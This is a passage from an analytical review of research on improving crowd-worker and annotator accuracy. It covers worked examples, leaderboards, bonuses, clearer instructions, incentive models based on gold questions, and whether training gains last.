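| Answered at least one test question | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| Answered all five | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Accuracy per test question | 59% | 57% | 59% |
| Mean accuracy of workers who answered all five | 59% | 58% | 60% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Doroudi and colleagues took the equal scores for examples and filtered validation as confirmation that good peer solutions teach as well as expert ones. The data are also compatible with a difference of about 6 to 8 points in either direction, more than half the gain from examples in the first experiment. The filter added at most 2 points. The second experiment had no untrained group, so it does not measure how much any of the three methods helped.

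Yet according to the paper's abstract, validating filtered solutions can be more effective than reading expert examples. That claim is based on 34 workers in the filtered group, whom the researchers selected after the experiment because their first solution had between 500 and 800 characters and their second had at least 1,000. These workers got 69 percent of the test questions right, 10 points more than the example group. They differed significantly from the workers who validated unfiltered solutions, but for the comparison with expert examples, the paper gives effect sizes and reports no significant difference.

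The 34 workers did not choose their solutions. The system assigned workers to the filtered group in rotation and drew the solutions from a pool, apparently at random, so the 34 should have resembled everyone else when they were assigned. But long solutions take more patience to check, and impatient workers may have left before the test, so the 34 who stayed may have been more persistent than the others who were given long solutions. Consistent with this, they spent an average of 11 minutes on each test question, longer than any full group.

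The other problem is that the limits of 500 and 1,000 characters were chosen after the data were collected. With enough possible cutoffs, some subgroup will do well by luck. If workers answered roughly equal numbers of questions, the remaining 108 in the filtered group who reached the test must have averaged only about 56 percent, less than the example group. A new experiment with cutoffs fixed in advance could settle whether long solutions teach more. Until then, the main comparison is better evidence, and it shows no advantage over expert examples. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) lists expert examples and validation together as effective ways of teaching, without this qualification.

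Three years later, *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere* (Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, 2019) tested a simpler use of crowd work. Workers wrote reviews comparing two similar products, and some first read one or two reviews by earlier workers without having to judge them. Reading randomly chosen reviews did not significantly improve their work. In a second experiment, reading reviews of sufficiently high quality did improve later work on a closely related task. Some of these good reviews helped more than others, so a requester who picks the best-rated work as training material will not necessarily pick the most helpful examples.

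The 2019 result and the earlier one both indicate that the choice of solution matters, though the two studies used different tasks and selection criteria. Someone still has to identify the good reviews, which is part of the work an expert would otherwise do, although judging a finished review is quicker than writing an exemplary one.

### Examples in ordinary labeling

Web searches and product reviews take several minutes each, while most labels take seconds. Requesters of simple labels often show examples too, usually labeled items with little or no explanation of the steps. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) tested examples followed by a qualifying test. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Adam's summary of their paper for a university course, describes four tasks: estimating the number of people in a picture, rating the sentiment of tweets, finding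 the word that did not belong in a list, and rating the credibility of tweets about world events. Workers in the training condition saw annotated examples and had to label some examples acceptably before starting. Others took a reading-comprehension test instead, and some could earn a bonus.

Nearly all the methods significantly improved quality on the first two tasks, and combining screening, training and bonuses gave the best labels. Screening with the reading test also improved quality, even though the test didn't teach workers how to label tweets, so selection probably accounts for some of the benefit credited to the examples.

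*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) made a cleaner comparison by giving workers six labeling tasks with or without example images. Labels were almost always more accurate with examples. Ambiguous examples, which lie close to the boundary between two labels, worked clearly better than random ones. This makes sense if workers already know the typical cases. Someone asked to mark pictures of dogs learns little from a labrador but may need to be told whether a toy dog counts. However, workers who saw only the names of the confusing concepts did better than those who saw each name with a picture, perhaps because a single picture represented the concept badly.

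Examples can also be chosen separately for each item. In *DEXA* (2020), a study from TU Wien, workers annotated biomedical text while software showed them similar sentences that experts had already labeled. These workers agreed with experts much more than a control group did, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The examples stayed on screen throughout, so the study did not measure how accurate workers would be without them. This will not matter to many requesters, provided they have expert-labeled examples to show.

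Data from a large marketplace support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) reports a median disagreement between workers of 0.101 on tasks with prominent examples and 0.128 on tasks without them. Workers also picked up the tasks with examples sooner, after a median of 23 minutes instead of 105. However, the examples were not assigned at random, and requesters who add them probably write clearer instructions too, which may explain some of the difference.

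### When practice should beat examples

The worked-example effect applies to beginners. As people learn more, it can reverse, so that solving problems teaches them more than reading solutions. Kalyuga and colleagues reported this expertise reversal effect in 2001. An experienced labeler gains little from reading an explanation of routine steps and could spend that time on difficult cases. The reversal may not hold for tasks that have no fixed procedure to master, such as reasoning about legal cases. In a 2013 study of legal reasoning by Nievelstein and colleagues, which Doroudi and colleagues cite, both beginners and advanced students learned more from examples.

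Hard web searches resemble legal cases in this respect. They also suit worked examples because untrained workers could already solve about half of them, so they presumably had the basic skills but not always a good strategy. Practice without corrections does little to help such workers, because people who never learn that their answers were wrong have no reason to change a poor strategy. However, the practice group answered only two questions, which is too few to fairly test the effect of long practice.

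Practice is more promising when workers know what to do but need to become quicker or more consistent. The practice group took 6.7 minutes per test question and gave about 4.9 correct answers per hour of testing, compared with 9.6 minutes and 3.8 correct answers for the example group. Counting training time, the example group would have spent more time in total after about seven test questions. The practice group may have been faster partly because its workers were tired or because slower workers quit during the long training phase. If practice itself makes workers faster and the effect lasts, a requester who pays by the hour and combines several answers to each question could do better with practiced workers than with more accurate but slower ones.

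## Scores, leaderboards, bonuses and clearer rules

Telling workers their accuracy without showing them which answers were wrong seems to help very little. The clearest gain in the experiments below is about two percentage points, from a leaderboard with a bonus for the best workers. Clearer instructions have raised accuracy by ten points or more. Instructions also matter when judging feedback, because they could have included some of what corrections teach.

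### Scores and leaderboards

*A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments* (Jin, Carman and Xie, 2016) reports three experiments on CrowdFlower. Workers judged whether documents were highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to a search query. Expert assessors had already judged the documents, with about equal numbers at each level, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Workers saw five documents per page and could judge about 100 in total. The researchers' server randomly assigned each arriving worker to a group and updated the scores after every page.

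In the first experiment, one group saw no scores and another saw each worker's own accuracy next to the group average. Two more groups saw a leaderboard. One leaderboard ranked workers by accuracy, and the other by accuracy multiplied by the number of answers, to encourage people to keep working. The scores used a smoothed version of accuracy:

smoothed accuracy = (correct answers + 5 × 1/3) / (answers given + 5)

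The formula treats every worker as having already made five guesses, a third of them right. Someone with five correct answers on the first page therefore scores 67 percent instead of 100, and can't win by quitting after a lucky start.

The table gives the average accuracy per worker in all three experiments, counting only workers who judged at least 50 documents.

| Experiment | Group | Workers | Mean accuracy |
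|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No score | 44 | 45.39% |
| 1 | Own accuracy and group average | 40 | 43.20% |
| 1 | Leaderboard by accuracy | 48 | 47.86% |
| 1 | Leaderboard by number correct | 39 | 47.06% |
| 2 | No score, no bonus | 26 | 42.19% |
| 2 | Bonus only | 28 | 42.59% |
| 2 | Bonus and leaderboard by accuracy | 27 | 43.84% |
| 2 | Bonus and leaderboard by number correct | 33 | 46.85% |
| 3 | Gold questions and bonus | 40 | 52.53% |
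| 3 | Gold questions, bonus and leaderboard | 45 | 54.82% |
| 3, repeated | Gold questions and bonus | 92 | 51.2% |
| 3, repeated | Gold questions, bonus and leaderboard | 105 | 52.9% |

None of the differences in the first experiment was statistically significant. The smallest p-value, for the accuracy leaderboard against no score, was 0.19 before correction for multiple comparisons. Jin and colleagues conclude that scores and leaderboards alone have little effect, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The 95 percent interval for the accuracy leaderboard's effect, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1 to 6 points. Two workers in the control group answered at random or gave the same answer every time. If they scored at chance level, removing them would reduce the difference between the groups by about a quarter.

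Still, a large effect would be surprising, because workers can learn little from a score. Even if a worker figures out that three of the five answers on a page were right, 40 sets of correct labels remain possible. Any gain probably comes from workers trying harder.

### Adding a bonus

In the second experiment, workers who finished in the top ten earned a $1 bonus. The bonus alone was associated with a gain of 0.4 points. The best group, which had a bonus and a leaderboard by number correct, was 4.3 points more accurate than the group with only a bonus. No pairwise comparison was significant after correction (smallest p = 0.14), although an overall test indicated that the four groups were not all equal (p = 0.019).

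Jin and colleagues conclude that money appears necessary to make workers compete, and that a leaderboard appears necessary to get the full benefit of a bonus. They acknowledge in a footnote that this finding was not significant. The claim about money also depends on comparing two experiments that used different documents. The two leaderboard groups beat the control group by an average of 2.1 points without a bonus, and beat the bonus-only group by an average of 2.8 points with one. The difference between these gains is far too small to show that a leaderboard needs a bonus to work.

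The third experiment added gold questions. Workers had to pass a five-question quiz, then answered one gold question on every page and had to stop if their accuracy on these fell below 60 percent. Both groups could win the bonus, but only one saw a leaderboard. That group was 2.3 points more accurate (p = 0.071). The researchers repeated the experiment three weeks later with about twice as many workers, and this time the difference was 1.7 points and significant (p = 0.039). If both p-values come from two-sided tests, combining the two runs gives an estimated gain of about 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2.

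This is the paper's firmest result, but both groups it compares got a score. CrowdFlower already told workers in the control group how accurate they were on the gold questions, so the leaderboard added a rank and a score based on all their answers. Both groups were also far more accurate than those in the earlier experiments. The documents differed, but much of the increase probably came from removing weak workers.

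A requester could not copy the leaderboard directly, because the server calculated scores from expert judgments of every document. Jin and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy from agreement between workers instead. This would work for questions of common knowledge, but it would lower the rank of anyone who was right when most people were wrong, such as the few meal labelers who knew that nuts contain all four nutrients.

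### Setting goals during training

A score might do more if workers had something to aim for. Rechkemmer and Yin (2020) tested this in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting*. Their 659 workers on Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of two meals and decided which contained more of a given nutrient. They first answered 12 questions, of which they got 71 percent right on average, and learned their accuracy overall and for each nutrient. The researchers randomly assigned them to seven groups. One had no goal, and the other six had one of three goals, set either by the researchers or by the workers themselves:

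- **Performance goal:** answer a certain number of the 12 final questions correctly. The researchers' target was ten.
- **Learning goal:** learn which foods are high in each nutrient.
- **Practice goal:** complete a certain number of the ten optional practice questions. The researchers' target was nine.

Everyone then took four short lessons with text and video. After each practice question, workers saw the correct answer and an explanation. They took the final test the same day and could return for 12 new questions two days later and again after a week, without feedback. Pay never depended on accuracy.

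Workers with a learning goal rated the lessons as more helpful than workers with the other two goals did. They also reported learning more than workers with a practice goal did. None of the three goal groups differed significantly from the group without a goal, so the study shows only that the type of goal affected how workers felt about the lessons, not whether having a goal did.

Goals had no detectable effect on performance. The seven groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved between the first and last tests of the session (p = 0.66), or in accuracy two days (p = 0.79) or a week later (p = 0.71). Among workers who said they were strongly motivated to learn, a learning goal from the researchers led to more improvement than a performance goal, but this advantage did not appear in the later tests. A requester who judged training by workers' ratings could therefore choose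 a more popular version that was no more effective.

Workers given a goal of completing nine practice questions did significantly more of them than any other group but learned no more. Across the whole study, though, workers who completed at least five practice questions improved more than those who completed fewer. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that many workers with an assigned goal answered the questions without much effort to learn. Among workers who completed all ten questions, those with an assigned practice goal improved by 1.01 correct answers out of 12, compared with 1.22 for those with other goals or none.

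Selection could produce the same pattern. People who choose to do ten optional questions for no extra pay are probably keener than average, and would have learned more anyway. When workers are assigned a goal, some less keen ones also finish, which lowers the finishers' average. The random assignment is better evidence than the comparison between people who practiced frequently and those who didn't, and it gives no sign that extra corrected practice helped people who had just taken the lessons.

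### Paying for correct answers to gold questions

An employer who pays for accuracy has to measure it, but usually knows the right answer to only a few items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem with a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of an employer who cannot see how hard someone works. The paper builds on *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), by four of the same five authors, which proposed monitoring annotators by the consistency of their own answers.

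The employer sees the annotator's answers to n gold questions and uses them to estimate the annotator's effort, θ. In one version of the model, θ is the probability that the annotator reads an item properly instead of answering at random. The employer announces a base payment and a bonus for everyone whose estimated effort reaches a pass mark, τ. The annotator then chooses the effort that maximizes

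value of the bonus × chance of passing − cost of effort.

An annotator who could slightly raise the chance of passing will do so only if the extra chance is worth more than the extra work. Effort therefore settles where the two are equal:

W × (increase in the chance of passing per unit of effort) = c

Here W is the value of the bonus to the annotator, and c is the cost of one more unit of effort.

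When the number of gold questions, n, is large, the estimate of effort follows a bell curve centered on the true effort, with a width proportional to 1/√n. In suitable units, an annotator's margin of safety is x = √n × (θ − τ), and the condition becomes W × √n × φ(x) = c, where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. As n grows, φ(x) must shrink like 1/√n, so x grows only like √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly φ(x)/x, so it falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

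The main result is that the employer can set a bonus that leads the annotator to choose the effort the employer would have demanded if effort were visible. The employer's loss from not seeing the effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). No contract that pays only a pass-or-fail bonus and leads to that same effort can guarantee a faster rate.

If annotators' effort were fixed, the risk of wrongly refusing someone the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. If 25 questions left a 10 percent risk, 100 would reduce it to about 0.01 percent with fixed effort, but only to about 4 percent if annotators respond to the test, because a more precise test lets them work closer to the pass mark. Pay in proportion to the gold-question score has a faster rate in the model, 1/n, but Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that it gives the employer less control over how much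 effort annotators choose.

The model does not include learning, since it assumes that annotators already know how to do the task and decide only how hard to try. It also assumes that they cannot recognize the gold questions, and so cannot save their effort for those questions.

The researchers tested this last point with 90 people on Prolific, who chose the safer of two chatbot responses in nine cases. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting two gold questions right. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like ordinary items with a clear answer. For the other half, they included an added instruction to pick a particular response. The averages on the remaining seven items were as follows.

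| Type of gold question | Got both right | Missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructs the worker which answer to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, but the advantage was only 4.1 points, less than a third of one item out of seven. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment cannot show how it affected accuracy. It does test whether an employer can detect careless work, which the model requires.

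### Clear rules compared with a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) did vary pay at random, and varied the instructions in the same experiment. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, 307 people on Prolific marked 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for wheelchair users or not. They worked under one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on screen throughout:

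- **Standard:** wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help.
- **Incomplete rules:** there must be no steps, apart from a small doorstep if technically necessary, and ramps must be safe and easy to use.
- **Full rules:** there must be no steps, a doorstep may be at most two centimeters high, and ramps must also have a handrail. Workers could judge the doorstep by asking whether they saw a stair or a mere doorstep.

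Half of the workers in the study could also earn a £3 bonus, two-thirds of their base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Accuracy was 74.9 percent with the standard, 77 percent with incomplete rules and 85.6 percent with full rules. Full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 points, a relative increase of 14 percent. Most of that gain came from the last few details, since incomplete rules raised accuracy by only about 2 points. The bonus raised accuracy by 1.9 points, from 78.2 to 80.1 percent. Given the spread between workers, the interval for that effect is about zero to 4 points.

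The bonus mostly made workers slower, increasing the time they spent per image by 27 percent, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds. Full rules increased it by only 15 percent compared with the standard. The bonus also gave workers a fairly weak reason to improve. Raising their accuracy from 75 to 80 percent would increase their chance of winning from about 53 to 68 percent, which is worth 46 pence on average. Workers also could not learn that the researchers required a handrail just by trying harder.

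The comparison favors the rules in one respect, because Laux and colleagues had used the same full rules to label the photographs. Workers given only the standard lost points for sensible answers that broke a rule they had never seen, such as accepting a short ramp without a handrail, which a wheelchair user may well manage. Some of the 10.7 points therefore reflect better knowledge of what the researchers wanted rather than better observation of the entrances. This is still a gain for a requester, because labels are useful only if workers apply the intended definition. In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), the group argues that AI developers have an economic reason to invest in both, though these figures support clearer guidance much more strongly.

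### Finding out what the instructions leave open

Requesters often do not know which details are missing. *In Search of Ambiguity*, whose results on example images came up earlier, describes a three-stage method for finding them:

1. **Find.** Workers read the draft instructions and search the web for images that these do not settle. They give each image a short name, such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve.** The requester picks some of the images and marks each as a yes or a no.
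3. **Label.** Software adds the marked images or their names to the instructions, and other workers label the data.

If the labels are still poor, the requester can repeat the first two stages. In a pilot, one worker submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog". The researchers had thought only of children's toys and learned that the phrase also means a small breed. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 of 15 submissions were valid, compared with nine of 15 when they could not.

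To test the last stage, the researchers wrote three short questions, each with two possible meanings. Nine workers per version labeled images from the same set of 40. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Names of ambiguous concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog": real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
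| "Dog": also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| "Fake dog": animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| "Fake dog": toys, statues and similar objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| "Toy dog": small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| "Toy dog": children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 |

Naming the ambiguous concepts raised average accuracy by 17 points over instructions without examples. Gains in ordinary projects would probably be smaller because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous images and some unusual meanings. The benefit was smallest when the intended meaning was the obvious one, as with children's toys.

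When "dog" included wolves and foxes and workers saw random examples, they were right on 98.6 percent of the clear images but only 41.7 percent of the ambiguous ones. The majority of nine workers was also wrong on the ambiguous images, so collecting more answers would not have solved the problem. Yet workers could extend a clarification to cases it did not mention. Those who saw a robot dog marked "no" also rejected stuffed toys, raising accuracy on the toys from 22 to 100 percent.

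### Why feedback can look stronger when instructions are poor

Corrections can reveal rules that the instructions left out. For example, a worker who marks a wolf as "not a dog" learns from the correction that the requester counts wolves as dogs. The control group in a feedback experiment isn't given this rule, so the measured gain includes the benefit of better instructions.

In an invented example, the instructions settle 80 percent of items, and workers get 95 percent of those right. On the other 20 percent, they have to guess what the requester wants and are right 40 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 40 = 84 percent. Workers then learn the missing rule from corrections, and their accuracy rises to 90 percent on the unsettled items and 94 percent overall, a gain of 10 points. If the requester had written the rule down at the start and workers had followed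 it equally well, workers with and without feedback would both have begun at 94 percent, and the corrections would have added almost nothing.

Several of the larger gains from corrections came in tasks where workers had to learn a convention, such as how much of a nutrient a meal needed for the dietitian to count it. A written threshold for each nutrient might have taught workers some of this, although they would still have needed to know what foods contain. Corrections improved the face boxes much less, and that task had little convention to learn, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that the convention explains the larger gains.

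None of the feedback experiments described so far also varied the clarity of the instructions. A test of both would need four groups, with clear or vague instructions and with or without corrections. If corrections helped only the workers with vague instructions, a requester would do better to rewrite the instructions, which costs the same however many workers there are. Gold questions would still help to find gaps in the instructions, because when half the workers get a question wrong, the instructions are often missing a rule.

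## How long the gains last

Researchers know little about whether feedback still makes annotators more accurate a day or a week later. Most of the main experiments tested workers on a few new items straight after training, and some kept giving feedback until the end.

| Study | Task | New items after feedback or training ended | Timing of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow and colleagues | Writing product reviews | None | Assessment never stopped |
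| Hettiachchi and colleagues | Drawing boxes around faces | None | Corrections never stopped |
| Ho and Yin | Several kinds of short task | 2 | Straight after |
| Mamykina and colleagues | Matching ingredients to nutrients | 5 meals | Straight after |
| Doroudi and colleagues | Answering web-search questions | 5 | Straight after, over roughly 35 to 50 minutes |
| Singla and colleagues | Classifying images | 10 or 16 | Straight after |
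| Rechkemmer and Yin | Comparing nutrients in meals | 12 per test | Same day, two days later and a week later |

Rechkemmer and Yin's study is the only one in the table with a delayed test. All seven of its groups took the same lessons, so the later tests could show whether the workers' goals made a difference, but not how much of the lessons' benefit remained.

A gain needs to last only as long as the worker keeps labeling. That may be just an hour, but a small number of people do most of the work, and many of them stay for weeks. In the three image projects that *A Glimpse Far into the Future* analyzed, the busiest fifth of workers completed about 90 percent of the tasks. The top 1 percent of those describing images each worked the equivalent of an estimated 45 eight-hour days. For these workers, it matters a great deal whether a correction from the first day still has an effect in the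 third week.

### Improvement during feedback, retention and transfer

Suppose a worker marking diseases in medical abstracts learns from a correction that migraine counts as a disease. The worker shows improvement during feedback by marking migraine for the rest of the hour while corrections continue, retention by still marking it the next week without corrections, and transfer by also marking other headache disorders that no correction mentioned. A worker can remember the answer for migraine for months without applying it to another disease, or understand the general rule and forget it within days.

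The size of a gain can depend heavily on when researchers measure it. In an invented example, the feedback group and the control group both start at 70 percent accuracy, and the control group then rises to 72 percent and stays there. The feedback group reaches 82 percent during the corrections, 78 percent on new items right after the corrections stop, and 74 percent a week later. Its gain over the control group therefore falls from 10 points to 6 and then to 2. An experiment that ended on the first day would have missed the drop from 6 points to 2.

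### Workers who talked in pairs

Ho and Yin found in experiments on Mechanical Turk that an improvement can disappear quickly. They adapted peer instruction, a teaching method in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a classmate and answer again. Students taught this way have done better on tests at the end of the semester, so crowd workers might also do better alone after discussing a task.

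Each job contained six tasks, four to do alone and two to discuss with a partner. In a discussion task, both partners first answered alone. They then saw each other's answers, had two minutes to talk in a chat room, and could change their answers. Workers were randomly assigned to do the two discussion tasks either first or last. They did not know the order in advance, which made it less likely that one order would deter more people than the other. The first two tasks showed the effect of discussion. Everyone did the third and fourth tasks alone, so these showed whether any effect carried over.

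In the first set of experiments, 388 workers distinguished huskies from malamutes, 382 read license plates and 250 transcribed five-second recordings. Workers made significantly fewer errors in all three tasks when they could talk. With enough votes per image, the majority was wrong on about 10 percent of the dog pictures after discussion, compared with about 20 percent when workers labeled alone. Workers who expected a discussion spent longer on their first answers to the dog pictures (21 seconds versus 16). But expecting to talk significantly improved first answers only in transcription, so most of the improvement came from the conversation itself.

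On the next two tasks, workers who had talked did no better than those who had not. This is unsurprising for license plates, because a partner who spots a misread digit corrects that answer but does not help with the next plate. Workers had more to learn from the dog pictures, but nobody told the pairs whether they had chosen the right breed.

Ho and Yin then tested whether discussion had a lasting effect if an expert gave feedback afterward or if the later tasks involved the same idea. Workers compared the nutrients in two photographed meals, as in Rechkemmer and Yin's study. Each question was based on an idea, such as nuts being a good source of protein. In two of the three experiments, workers learned after each discussion whether their final answer was right and spent at least 15 seconds on an expert's explanation.

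| Expert feedback after discussion | Topics of the later solo tasks | Workers | p-value for a difference in later solo work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Same as in the discussions | 386 | 0.844 |
| Yes | Chosen at random | 432 | 0.384 |
| Yes | Same as in the discussions | 334 | 0.019 |

Workers did significantly better alone only when they had received expert feedback and the later tasks covered the same topics. Even this result is fairly weak, since adjusting for the three tests raises its p-value to about 0.06. The tests also seem to treat partners' scores as independent even though partners labeled the same items, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

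In a follow-up experiment, all 494 workers received expert feedback on the first two tasks, and some also discussed those tasks. On the next two tasks, the error rate was 22.7 percent for workers who had only received feedback and 27.3 percent for those who had also talked. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093), but the p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about 1 point fewer errors with discussion to 10 points more. Discussion therefore added little or no benefit beyond the feedback. Ho and Yin conclude that the feedback probably caused the earlier improvement. This is likely, although the follow-up had no group without feedback.

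The chat logs suggest why conversation alone did not help. Pairs often found the reason for the right answer but tied it to the particular foods in front of them. For example, they might agree that peanut butter has more protein than a banana, and then have to compare peanut butter with cream cheese.

These experiments could also have missed a modest lasting benefit. Judging by the spread of scores in the follow-up, the estimates for the two meal experiments that found no significant effect were uncertain by about 6 points either way. Workers had only two conversations of two minutes each, whereas students in a course repeat the exercise for months and hear the teacher's explanation when they are still confused.

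### Search tips a week later

*Measuring improvement in user search performance resulting from optimal search tips* (Moraveji and colleagues, 2011) compared people who saw tips about features of a search tool with a control group that did not. Each tip appeared alongside a task designed to benefit from it. In a follow-up about a week later, nobody saw any tips, but the people who had seen them before still searched more efficiently than the control group.

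This is evidence that people retained a gain in efficiency, not in accuracy. Someone who learns to limit a search to one website may find an answer faster, but the answer may be no more accurate. Like the tips in Crowd Coach, these tips were instruction rather than feedback. The researchers had matched each tip to a suitable task, so the initial benefit was probably larger than it would be in ordinary searching, where people first have to realize that a feature would help.

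A tip about a feature may also be easier to remember than the lessons of a typical labeling task. The searcher has to remember one fact, and every later use of the feature is a reminder, while a labeler may have to remember a dozen exceptions, some of which come up only once in several hundred items. The result makes it plausible that the effects of brief training can last a week, but it does not show that corrected labelers would stay more accurate for that long.

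### Months of work without training

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* reports that accuracy hardly changes with practice alone. The table gives the figures behind this finding for workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Workers | Length of project | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 9 months | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 3 months | 88.4% | 87.5% |
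| Checking others' questions and answers | 177 | 3 months | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by an average of about 3 points, up or down. Their accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Workers did get faster with experience. Those checking answers took 4.5 seconds per item at first and less than 3.4 seconds later.

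These figures are a useful baseline for a delayed test. If workers who had received corrections were still 5 points more accurate after two months, ordinary practice would be unlikely to explain the difference. Workers' skills also did not seem to fade while they kept working, although the data cannot show what would happen after a long break.

Nobody systematically showed the workers their mistakes, so they had little reason to change their answers. The image describers also had very little room to improve, since they started at almost 98 percent. The results therefore don't show that the workers could not learn.

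The choice of workers matters too. Only 177 of the 3,913 people who checked answers completed 100 tasks. Those who stayed may already have been good at the task, and the people with the most to learn could have left early. According to the paper, many workers learned over their first few tasks and then leveled off, so feedback might have helped them keep learning.

The measure of accuracy could also have hidden some learning. It relied on other workers' majority votes, which matched the researchers' judgments in 98.2 percent of 1,000 cases. But a worker who learned to spot an error that most others missed would have lost points for it.

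The same researchers also ran a randomized experiment in which 1,134 workers checked descriptions of images. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions, including three gold questions. Some workers had to score 96 percent on their latest 30 gold questions to guarantee their work would be accepted, and others had to score 70 percent. Half the workers could see their current score and how it changed after each task, while the rest learned only whether the requester had accepted their work.

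Average scores were between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups. Neither the stricter requirement (p = 0.45) nor the visible score (p = 0.13) had a significant effect on accuracy, but they did affect which workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96 percent requirement and could see their scores, 200 stopped after falling below it. Workers with the 70 percent requirement usually continued after a period of low scores, and often brought their scores back above 96 percent.

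A continuously updated score therefore seems to do little for accuracy, even over many tasks, which agrees with the experiments on leaderboards. But workers had almost nothing to learn from these gold questions, because the researchers had made them obvious. In one, workers had to judge whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Someone who gets this wrong has probably stopped paying attention, so an explanation would teach them little.

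### A year of feedback at IBM

The IBM study by Rosenthal and colleagues ran for much longer than the other feedback studies. It compared seven in-house annotators with 40 at an outside company. The researchers replied personally to the in-house annotators, but sent their replies to the others in batches through the company's intermediary, who decided how to pass them on. Both groups wrote conversations meant to be difficult for a document-based chatbot, searched for better passages and corrected the chatbot's draft answers.

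The study began with a pilot, in which both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers then gave feedback, improved the instructions and added automatic hints to the software. The table compares average conversations from the pilot with those from the main phase. An edited answer counts as a sign of quality because it suggests the question was hard enough for the chatbot to get something wrong.

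| Average per conversation | Outside group, pilot | In-house group, pilot | Outside group, main phase | In-house group, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Chatbot answers edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The in-house group improved far more by these totals, but much of its lead came from writing longer conversations. The share of chatbot answers that needed editing rose from about 28 to 71 percent in the outside group and from about 41 to 92 percent in the in-house group. These are increases of 44 and 52 points, so the in-house group, which had direct contact, gained only slightly more on this measure. Its advantage was clearer in the number of different passages per question, which rose from about 1.1 in both groups to 2.3 in the in-house group and 1.7 in the outside group.

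Even these smaller differences may not be due to direct feedback. Annotators were not randomly assigned to the groups or paid equally, and the groups also differed in experience. Five of the seven in-house annotators had at least five years of experience, while 16 of the 24 outside annotators who answered a survey had less than three. On the other hand, the outside company had already rejected 309 of its group's 800 conversations, so the table shows that group's better work.

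In a later review, in-house annotators accepted 87 percent of their own group's conversations and 69 percent of the outside group's. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred conversations from their own group. The automatic hints also encouraged editing, so some of the increase could have come from annotators trying to satisfy the software.

The paper concludes that closer feedback reduced quantity and diversity. The outside group produced about 5,000 conversations, compared with 1,500 from the in-house group, but it had almost six times as many people. On average, each outside annotator produced about 125 conversations and each in-house annotator about 214. In-house annotators spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, compared with 30 to 45 for outside annotators, but their conversations were nearly twice as long, so the time per question was about the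 same.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. Conversations from the in-house group drew on a larger number of different passages. Forty people may well think of a wider range of questions than seven, but the paper gives no measure of variety across conversations.

The study therefore gives some evidence that annotators can do better work while they keep receiving detailed guidance. It does not show whether the gains last without feedback, because the feedback never stopped, and the paper does not track quality from month to month. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) describes a five-week study of the Search Dashboard that has the same limitation. The dashboard showed people how their searching compared with that of experts, and they began to write longer queries and click more deliberately. This was a change in search behavior rather than annotation, and the description does not report whether the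 new habits lasted after people stopped using the dashboard.

### Testing accuracy after a delay

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned feedback to annotators and then tested their unassisted accuracy days or weeks later. Such an experiment would not be especially difficult. *Crowd Guilds* randomly divided 300 Mechanical Turk workers into two groups and gave them tasks every day for two weeks. Both groups assessed other workers' work, but only one received the resulting feedback. It tested whether these assessments produced accurate reputations. A similar experiment could end the feedback after the first week and give both groups the same new items, with known answers, at the end of the second.

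The main practical difficulty would be attrition, so the researchers would need to pay everyone well to take the final test, including people who had stopped working. The test should include some items like those the workers had been corrected on and others that applied the same rule to unfamiliar cases. If workers improved only on the familiar items, a requester could expect the gain to last only as long as similar items kept appearing.

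## What counts as a correct preference between two AI responses

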